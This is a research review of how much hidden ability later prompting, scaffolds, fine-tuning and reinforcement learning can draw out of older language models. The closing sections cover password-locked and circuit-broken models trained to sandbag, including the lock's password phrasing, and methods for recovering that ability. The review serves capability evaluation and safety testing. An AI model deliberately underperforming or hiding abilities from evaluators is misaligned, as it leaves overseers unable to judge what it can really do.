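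McFadyen and colleagues also looked at why the newer models did better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark that could be analysed this way, and they usually solved those tasks more consistently. Their token savings were less consistent. These results suggest that many of the tasks were beyond the older models in this scaffold even with a large token budget, so the older models did not fail only because they needed too many tokens.

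These results don't show how later elicitation methods would affect a model several years old. Opus 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) came out only ten months apart, and the hacking results cover models from a single year. The first GPT-4 snapshot is more than two years older than o3, but McFadyen and colleagues tested no version of GPT-4. GPT-4 might gain even less than o3 did from a 50-million-token budget, but that is an extrapolation.

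### Why a later method can fail on an old model

AISI says that, until recently, many models soon stopped benefiting from larger budgets because they had difficulty tracking the state of a task, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. These abilities matter more as runs get longer. A scaffold can give a model another thousand turns, but the model still has to track which passwords it has tried and detect when its approach isn't working.

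Summarising the history only partly solves the problem of lost state, because the model writes the summaries itself and has to continue without any important detail it leaves out. An older model may lose more detail this way, and may also have to summarise more often. gpt-4-32k-0314 had a context of only about 32,000 tokens, so it would have had to summarise several times before reaching 130,000 tokens, the point at which McFadyen and colleagues' models first summarised.

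Newer models can also run out of context. Starace's scaffolds sometimes produced more text than would fit in the 200,000-token context windows of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When rerunning failed attempts, Starace had the scaffold drop the oldest tool outputs to make room. Without a similar fix, an old model given an elaborate scaffold might score lower because its context overflowed, even if the planning and checking steps were useful.

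Extra turns help less when a model recovers poorly from errors. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs have time to finish. It should eventually rise, because the extra turns only prolong runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake or chosen a hopeless approach. A model that rarely recovers from mistakes would reach that point sooner.

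METR (2026) saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds when it tried the Claude Code scaffold with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. Its later tests showed that even a current model, Claude Opus 4.5, can use Claude Code badly. In one run, the model wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how often it could query a function, it used up most of its queries with a script that did not print the results.

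Unfamiliar tool formats are a different problem because evaluators can often fix them. A model that never learned a modern tool-call format may fail every task, as Dettmers's small open models did before simple repairs to their tool calls. METR reasonably left out GPT-3.5 when measuring a trend, but this leaves open whether a simple adapter would have been enough.

AISI could not say exactly how much of the difference between the older and newer models it tested came from the scaffold. It used the same type of scaffold for all of them and concluded that the ability to benefit from long runs depends on the model. That is likely, but the scaffold may still suit newer models better, especially if its developers had those models in mind.

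Some evidence, however, suggests that an older model can depend more on its scaffold than a newer one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because it combines two Opus checkpoints and covers fewer scaffolds for them. Still, a well-designed scaffold can make up for weaknesses that a newer model no longer has. Whether a later method helps an old checkpoint may depend on whether the method supplies a missing skill or requires the model to have it already.

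### Many short attempts instead of one long run

METR's staff have been wrong about older models reaching a limit. Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026), describes METR's early results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research. METR's researchers thought the problems were far beyond the models they tested, which included o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the first scores rose steadily, the researchers expected the curves to flatten soon. The curves seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but this effect disappeared as METR collected more data.

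This can be reconciled with AISI's account of older models that quickly stopped improving if the models got stuck within a run but sometimes did better when they started again. Becker's curves plot the best result from a growing number of separate attempts, and he notes that a single attempt typically levels off as it goes on.

McFadyen and colleagues found support for this explanation when they compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, scoring the shorter runs by pass@10. Averaged over the six models, splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6% and on TerminalBench from 65.7% to 72.0%. On all five benchmarks, older models tended to gain more from the split than newer ones, with correlations between release date and gain ranging from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2,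 GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

Older models also solved fewer tasks in a single run, which left them more room to improve, so better use of fresh starts may not fully explain their larger gains. An evaluator who gave an old checkpoint one very long run could easily underestimate it. Splitting the same tokens across ten attempts would often work better, as long as each attempt was long enough to make progress. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget helped only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens.

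The large gains that Becker describes for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from repeated sampling, which is older than any of these models, so they did not depend on a later invention. The very long runs that suit newer models, however, rely on more recent techniques for managing context. RE-Bench also suits repeated attempts better than most benchmarks do, because a model can usually see its score as it works and a scaffold can keep the best result.

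## Later prompting and fine-tuning applied to old weights

In 2022 researchers found that language models did far better on arithmetic problems when prompted to write out their working first. The method changed only the prompt, and one of the models that improved was about two years old. Researchers have since achieved similar gains in older open models with small amounts of fine-tuning. Those gains are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as bring out those it already had.

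### Asking for intermediate steps

Researchers usually prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a few examples, each containing a question and a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used eight examples that also included the steps between question and answer. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, led large models to write out their own steps before answering. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got the same behaviour without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step."

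The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MultiArith, an easier set. The checkpoint text-davinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, and PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Checkpoint | Age when tested | Test | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | About two years | MultiArith, eight examples | 8.1% | 44.3% |
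| text-davinci-002 | Under a year | MultiArith, no examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Under a year | GSM8K, eight examples | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | Under a year | GSM8K, eight examples | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Only the first row is a re-test of an old model. Kojima and colleagues ran the original GPT-3 through OpenAI's API in April and May 2022. The name "davinci" includes no date, so OpenAI could in principle have changed the weights since 2020. That would make the weights newer but would not affect the gain, since both scores come from the same weeks.

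The method was hardly newer than text-davinci-002 itself. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in 2021, before OpenAI released the checkpoint, but they did not measure its effect. When Kojima and colleagues tested that prompt, the model scored 72.2% on MultiArith, close to the 78.7% it scored with their own prompt.

Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gain. A model might benefit just from producing more tokens, so they had it write a row of dots before its answer. The steps might just remind it of relevant facts, so they had it write the steps after the answer. Neither version did much better than ordinary prompting, which suggests that the model uses the steps to reach its answer.

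Some of the other gains came from a poor baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting appeared to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues used a different phrase, "The answer is", to get the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step prompting.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K from 4.9% to 4.1%. When Kojima and colleagues asked GPT-2, from 2019, to think step by step, its score on MultiArith fell from 3.2% to 2.2%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Like long token budgets, the method requires a skill that the weakest models lack.

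Results also depend on who writes the prompt. Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but with a third colleague's prompt the model did the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

Developers have since trained models to do the explicit reasoning that prompts used to elicit, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes, and today's reasoning models produce long chains of steps by default. New prompting methods still help models that answer directly. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 7.87 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the science benchmark GPQA and 9.73 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. These are gains over direct answers, so they don't show that the method beats the models' own reasoning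 modes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of eight points on GPQA and one of 39 points on GSM8K are hard to compare, because a point may be much harder to win on one benchmark than on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain is

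C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach the improved score without the new method.

Google trained the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. On GSM8K, the smaller version scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the larger one scored 17.9% without it, despite having about nine times the compute (540/62). The compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting is therefore at least about nine.

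Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above five, and some had a gain above 20. When a method involved fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues worked from the scores in other papers and ran no new experiments.

The measure is easy to misread when a method helps with only some tasks. Toolformer is a model of about 6 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, on tests of facts, maths and dates. But it did not improve significantly at translation, even with a translation tool, so its gain there was about one. Someone who saw only the figure of 20 might assume the model was better at everything, as a model with 20 times the compute usually is.

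The gain also depends on the model's size. Chain-of-thought prompting made the smallest PaLM slightly worse at GSM8K, so its compute-equivalent gain there was below one. The gain can be very large on tasks where extra compute barely helps. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, one estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark when fine-tuning was combined with voting among many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also think the PaLM comparison overstates the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, because Google trained the largest version on too little data for its size. They found smaller gains with another family of models.

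For old checkpoints, it would be useful to know how fast the total gain grows after release. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient, partly because they relied on an "average task" that they could not define well.

### s1: fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

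Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model Alibaba had released four months earlier, in September 2024. They gathered about 59,000 questions, mostly in maths, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, and from the rest picked 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to need long reasoning. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

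They also used a simple trick called budget forcing. When the model is about to output the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning and often corrects a mistake.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
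| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview, for comparison | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

AIME is an American maths contest for strong high-school students. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so the model's scores correspond to 8, then 15, then 17 correct answers. It outscored o1-preview, a leading reasoning model released in the same month as Qwen2.5, on both maths tests but not on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. This is consistent with the fine-tuning improving the model's reasoning but adding little to its knowledge of science.

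Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the ability to reason was "already present" in the model and that fine-tuning activated it. Two of their results support this. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, which is not clearly better than the 50.0% from training on 1,000. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model must have learned more from the style of reasoning than from the answers.

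Other results are harder to explain if fine-tuning only activates abilities the model already had. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples chosen only for variety of subject gave a score of 26.7% on AIME, no better than before fine-tuning. Sampling 64 answers per question from the original model and taking the most common one also did not match the fine-tuned model. But voting can fail even if the model often finds the right answer, because a wrong answer may be more common.

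*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the same experiment, interprets it as showing that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. This goes further than the evidence, because a newer model wrote the examples and *s1* does not separate what the examples brought out of Qwen from what they added.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem to some extent, because the model learns from its own attempts. In the version for maths and code, the model tries each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI and DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to build their first reasoning models.

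Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. For maths, they compared base models from 2024 (several sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other researchers had since trained this way. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

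An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold at once:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

Training triples the success rate on A, but the model stops producing its rare solution to B. The trained model therefore does much better than the untrained one with one attempt per problem, but much worse with 256.

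A model can also reach a correct number by luck, which would inflate the score at high k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one attempt was sound throughout. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions for only two problems.

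If Yue and colleagues are right, sampling an old checkpoint hundreds of times could reveal much of what later reinforcement learning will make reliable, at least where a program can check the answers. Their base models got no worked examples in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked examples generally raise base models' scores on MATH500, so part of the trained models' lead when each model gets one attempt may come from weak prompting of the base models.

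Better sampling can sometimes replace the training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws answers from a base model in proportion to a power of their original probability, which makes likely answers even likelier. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 69% and 31%. Doing this calculation for every possible long answer isn't feasible, so the method approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and keeping or rejecting each change. With one final answer per question, it did about as well as a leading form of reinforcement learning, without any training or outside checker.

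That method is a true re-test because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) develops it further and applies it to three checkpoints from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Its scores for competing methods come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

The main reply is that a falling total of solved problems can hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, while it stopped solving others it had solved before.

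The new successes alone are weak evidence of new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The problem then looks unsolvable, but a second round of 256 attempts would solve it about 23% of the time without any training. A second experiment avoids this objection. Training the model only on problems where all eight of its training attempts had failed raised its overall pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. So the decline that Yue and colleagues saw depends partly on which problems are used for training.

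*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. On problems the base model rarely solves, training may settle on a common wrong approach before the model has produced a correct solution to learn from. If so, the losses come more from the training method than from any limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) helps explain why the two sides can look at similar results and disagree. A long solution works only if every step does, so the chances multiply. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, so it would usually fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36% per attempt. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a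 problem that it almost never could before. An evaluator worried about what the model can do would have to count that as a new ability, regardless of how the model gained it.

The starting model limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found the method ineffective when the model's initial success rate was too low, as with its 3-billion-parameter model. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a rough consensus that such training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on tasks slightly too hard for it.

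Two papers from November 2026 lean towards the view that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens abilities a model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning mainly as sharpening, though it allows that long training can expand a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

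The sharpening view seems the better default for short training runs on small open models, which most of these experiments used. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model outperform its base model at high k. They also suggested that the model might learn more if it could act in an environment over many turns, as the agents in the SWE-bench and hacking tests do.

### Examples written by a later model

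Yue and colleagues found a different result with distillation, in which a model is trained on examples from a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1. The fine-tuned version scored well above the original no matter how many attempts each was given.

The two kinds of training differ in where the solutions come from. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself produces, while fine-tuning on a teacher's text makes that text more likely even if the student would never have written it. The text may contain a theorem the student never learned, or a way of breaking up a problem that it would not have tried in a thousand attempts.

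Scores collected by Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the choice of teacher model affects how well fine-tuning works. Three teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning, each using the reasoning of a different model.

| Fine-tuned model | Teacher | Teacher's score | Number of examples | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 50.0% | 17,000 | 43.3% |
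| s1, without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 17,000 | 63.3% |

The students rank in the same order as their teachers, and each scores below its own teacher. This is only suggestive, because there were 30 problems and the training data differed. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a stronger version of their model, s1.1. It used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). If fine-tuning only switched on an ability that Qwen already had, there would be less reason to expect a better teacher to produce a better student. But a better teacher might also just give clearer demonstrations, which would bring out more of what the student already knew.

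*Physics of Language Models* found that fine-tuning a whole model did not supply missing reasoning skills unless it went on for about as long as the original training. By that standard, s1's 26 minutes of fine-tuning could not have taught Qwen to reason from scratch. The most likely explanation is that Qwen already had most of the component skills and learned from Gemini's examples how to combine them, perhaps along with some new techniques.

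Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation cannot improve the largest existing models, because it needs a better model as the teacher. An evaluator testing a leading model at release therefore has no such teacher, but one who re-tests it two years later has many. If the old model does much better after distillation, the evaluator has learned what someone could turn it into, which matters for weights that anyone can download, but not how much ability the first test missed.

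The old model's own correct answers are a safer source of examples. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them, and a Python interpreter identified the solutions that worked. Fine-tuning the smallest model on those solutions improved performance more than switching to a model with 22 times the training compute. No stronger model supplied the reasoning, although the interpreter did add information about which solutions were right. Researchers can directly check whether a method brings out all of an ability without adding to it only in experiments with deliberately hidden abilities, where they know beforehand what the model can do.

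### The debate over an "AI overhang"

Some people in AI safety call the unused ability in released models "overhang". If the overhang is large, a model that passed its safety tests may already be able to do things its developer would have considered too dangerous, and people only need to find out how to get it to do them.

Those who think older models have a lot of unused ability point to GPT-3. When OpenAI released it, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do, and rewriting eight examples in its prompt raised its MultiArith score from 8.1% to 44.3%. AI companies also move on to the next model before they have studied the last one thoroughly, and few researchers return to older models. Failing to name an unused ability today is weak evidence that there is none, since few people in 2020 could have named chain-of-thought prompting.

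Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes a related case from the developer's side, comparing a base model to a Formula 1 car that teams improve all season without replacing the chassis or engine. In one of its examples, a better second round of post-training raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48. According to the article, post-training can also teach new skills, but bringing out existing behaviour is far more efficient, because in maths, reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more than training on millions of written solutions.

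The same facts can support the opposite conclusion about current models. If reinforcement learning is so good at bringing out ability, developers who use a lot of it before release leave less for others to find. This fits METR's experience with GPT-4, where OpenAI's own training helped far more than a year of METR's work on scaffolds. Sceptics of a large overhang also say that today's models often fail in ways that look like a lack of ability, such as misunderstanding the logic of an unfamiliar program. A prompt written for one such task may help mainly by supplying its human author's insight.

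A direct test would apply the best current methods to the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago and see whether those models reach today's level. The s1 experiment did something similar on a small scale. With the help of a newer teacher model, an ordinary model surpassed a leading reasoning model of the same age in maths but remained well behind it in science. The GPT-3 result is cleaner because the weights did not change, but developers now train their models to do what that prompt got GPT-3 to do.

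The overhang is therefore probably smaller than it was in 2020 for maths and programming, where programs can check the answers and developers train heavily. There is less reason to expect a smaller overhang for tasks whose results are hard to check, or for dangerous tasks that developers avoid training on. For example, a determined group might still get much more help towards a biological weapon from an open model than its release tests suggested.

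## Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

The s1 experiment and the dispute over reinforcement learning both left open whether training had added an ability or brought out an existing one. Researchers who hide an ability in a model themselves can check how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary.

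### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they did it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a capable model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, on GPT-4's solutions to make it as good as possible.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the capable one. It then made a real but poor attempt at each problem.
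3. They trained another copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to give the strong model's answers when the password was present and the weak model's answers when it was absent.

The password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best." This taught the model to respond only to the exact password.

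The locked model's score with the password gives a known ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to reach that ceiling without the password on four tasks: programming, competition maths, explaining the mistake in faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the task required a long answer. Going from four examples to 512 added little. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. On the code explanations, the score stayed well below the ceiling however many reference explanations the model trained on. It got close only with examples from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

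Poor examples also limited the recovery. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but were often still far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens tests such as Anthropic's early evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Someone re-testing Claude 3 today could use much better examples, but those are more likely to teach it something new.

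Training on one branch of maths, or one level of difficulty, restored the hidden ability in the others. In a model locked on both programming and maths, training on examples from one raised scores on the other. Recovery still spread across subjects when each had its own password, although on MMLU the amount varied by subject.

### When there are no good examples

For a dangerous task, an evaluator may lack expert solutions but still be able to tell whether an attempt worked. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this with simple forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times.

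Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It worked less well in maths, where the model, imitating Pythia-1B, rarely produced a correct answer to reward. It failed on models that the researchers had locked to output random text. Those models still had the ability, so failed reinforcement learning is weak evidence that an old checkpoint lacks an ability, particularly if the checkpoint never succeeded at the task during training. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre solutions before reinforcement learning helped a lot.

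### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the 2025 study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity, could not. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this advice depends on how the ability was hidden.

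*Reference-Grafting* tested fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the scores without and with the password. But it recovered at most 19% of the gap on a "circuit-broken" model, which had been further trained to disrupt its internal activity whenever the password is missing. That model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four points of its original level.

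The paper's own method, grafting, measures one quantity inside the model when the password is present and sets it to the same value when the password is absent. Grafting carries almost no information about the questions, so it can hardly teach the model the answers. It matched fine-tuning on the ordinary locks but failed on the circuit-broken model. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged only by which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much usable ability a method has restored.

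*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from fine-tuning the released models, which come from the Mistral family. The table shows accuracy without the password.

| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
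|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Retraining a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Here, prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on the models with plain locks. Fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models than on the plain ones, and its results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model. The two papers fine-tuned different locked models, which may explain why their results disagree.

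Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models prompted to answer wrongly. On MMLU, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while LoRA raised it to only 57%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the examples raised the score only from 17% to 20%, while LoRA raised it to 74%. An evaluator who tried only one method would have underestimated one of these models.

### Abilities that nobody hid on purpose

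Tests on locked models, which are trained to hide an ability, show how well a method undoes that training, but most abilities missed in old checkpoints were not deliberately hidden. Two studies from 2024 found hidden abilities in models that had not been trained to hide them.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Ordinary prompts started to work after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others.

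Park and colleagues also tested the models at each stage of training by exaggerating the colour value in the prompt or by adjusting the models' internal activity in the direction associated with blue. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked earlier, which suggests that they were not simply supplying the missing ability. The researchers conclude that the models first learn to combine size and colour, and only later learn to do so in response to an ordinary prompt.

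The researchers found a similar case with photographs of celebrities. From around 500,000 training steps, a model could produce images of women wearing hats when the researchers adjusted its internal activity, but it still could not do so from an ordinary prompt after two million steps. These are small image models combining a few simple features, so the results show that such a delay can happen but do not show how common it is in language models.

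Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared test formats. An evaluator can test whether a model predicts the last word of a passage by reading off the probability it assigns to the right word. The evaluator can also prompt the model to say which word is most likely to come next, but then the model has to understand the question as well. Hu and Frank made a similar comparison for grammar, and for two kinds of reasoning they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one from a list.

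The tests covered 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simpler format generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The Pythia models mostly did not follow it. In OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, abilities also appeared earlier in training when tested with the simpler formats.

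Hu and Frank varied model size and training time, not release date, but older models are often smaller and less trained, so a demanding format may hide more of what they can do. Putting an old checkpoint in a modern scaffold can make this worse, because the model has to handle the scaffold's tools and instructions as well as the task. Simpler formats also have a drawback, because a model that picks the right step in a laboratory procedure from four options may be unable to write the procedure, which is what would help someone carry it out.

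### Signs that training revealed an ability

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the type of training alone does not show whether an ability is new. The experiments above suggest four better signs, though each can mislead.

**A few examples are enough.** Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. A model's loss on an answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. That is 1 bit at 50% and 3 bits at 12.5%. Their measure is

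EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − the final model's average loss on new examples)

EDL adds up how far the loss on each training example exceeds the final loss. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and finish at 0.2. The first has losses of 3, 1 and then 0.2 on every later example, so its EDL is 2.8 + 0.8, or 3.6 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 1.4 bits, so its EDL is about 1,400 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability before training.

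*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That seems like too few parameters to store a complex new skill.

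A single example can teach a model the expected answer format, though. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "a simple addition problem" until an example shows it that the evaluator wants a number. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring an ability. A sudden gain may mean only that the old test rejected correct answers in the wrong format. A slow gain doesn't rule out a hidden ability either, since the locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU to recover an ability they certainly had.

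**Unrelated or uninformative training can also reveal hidden abilities.** Niyigaba and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-32B, which a prompt had told to answer wrongly. Its MMLU score rose from 27% to 56%, averaged over five runs. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, and random noise teaches a model nothing, so the gain must reflect knowledge the model already had. But in *Reference-Grafting*, noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on the eleven password-locked models, so a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

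Training on bad examples can have a similar effect. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few of the weak model's poor answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In a toy version of the experiment, scores rose only in models locked by fine-tuning, not in those trained with the lock from the start. The extra training may just have disturbed a fragile lock. If so, the same test could miss an ability hidden in another way.

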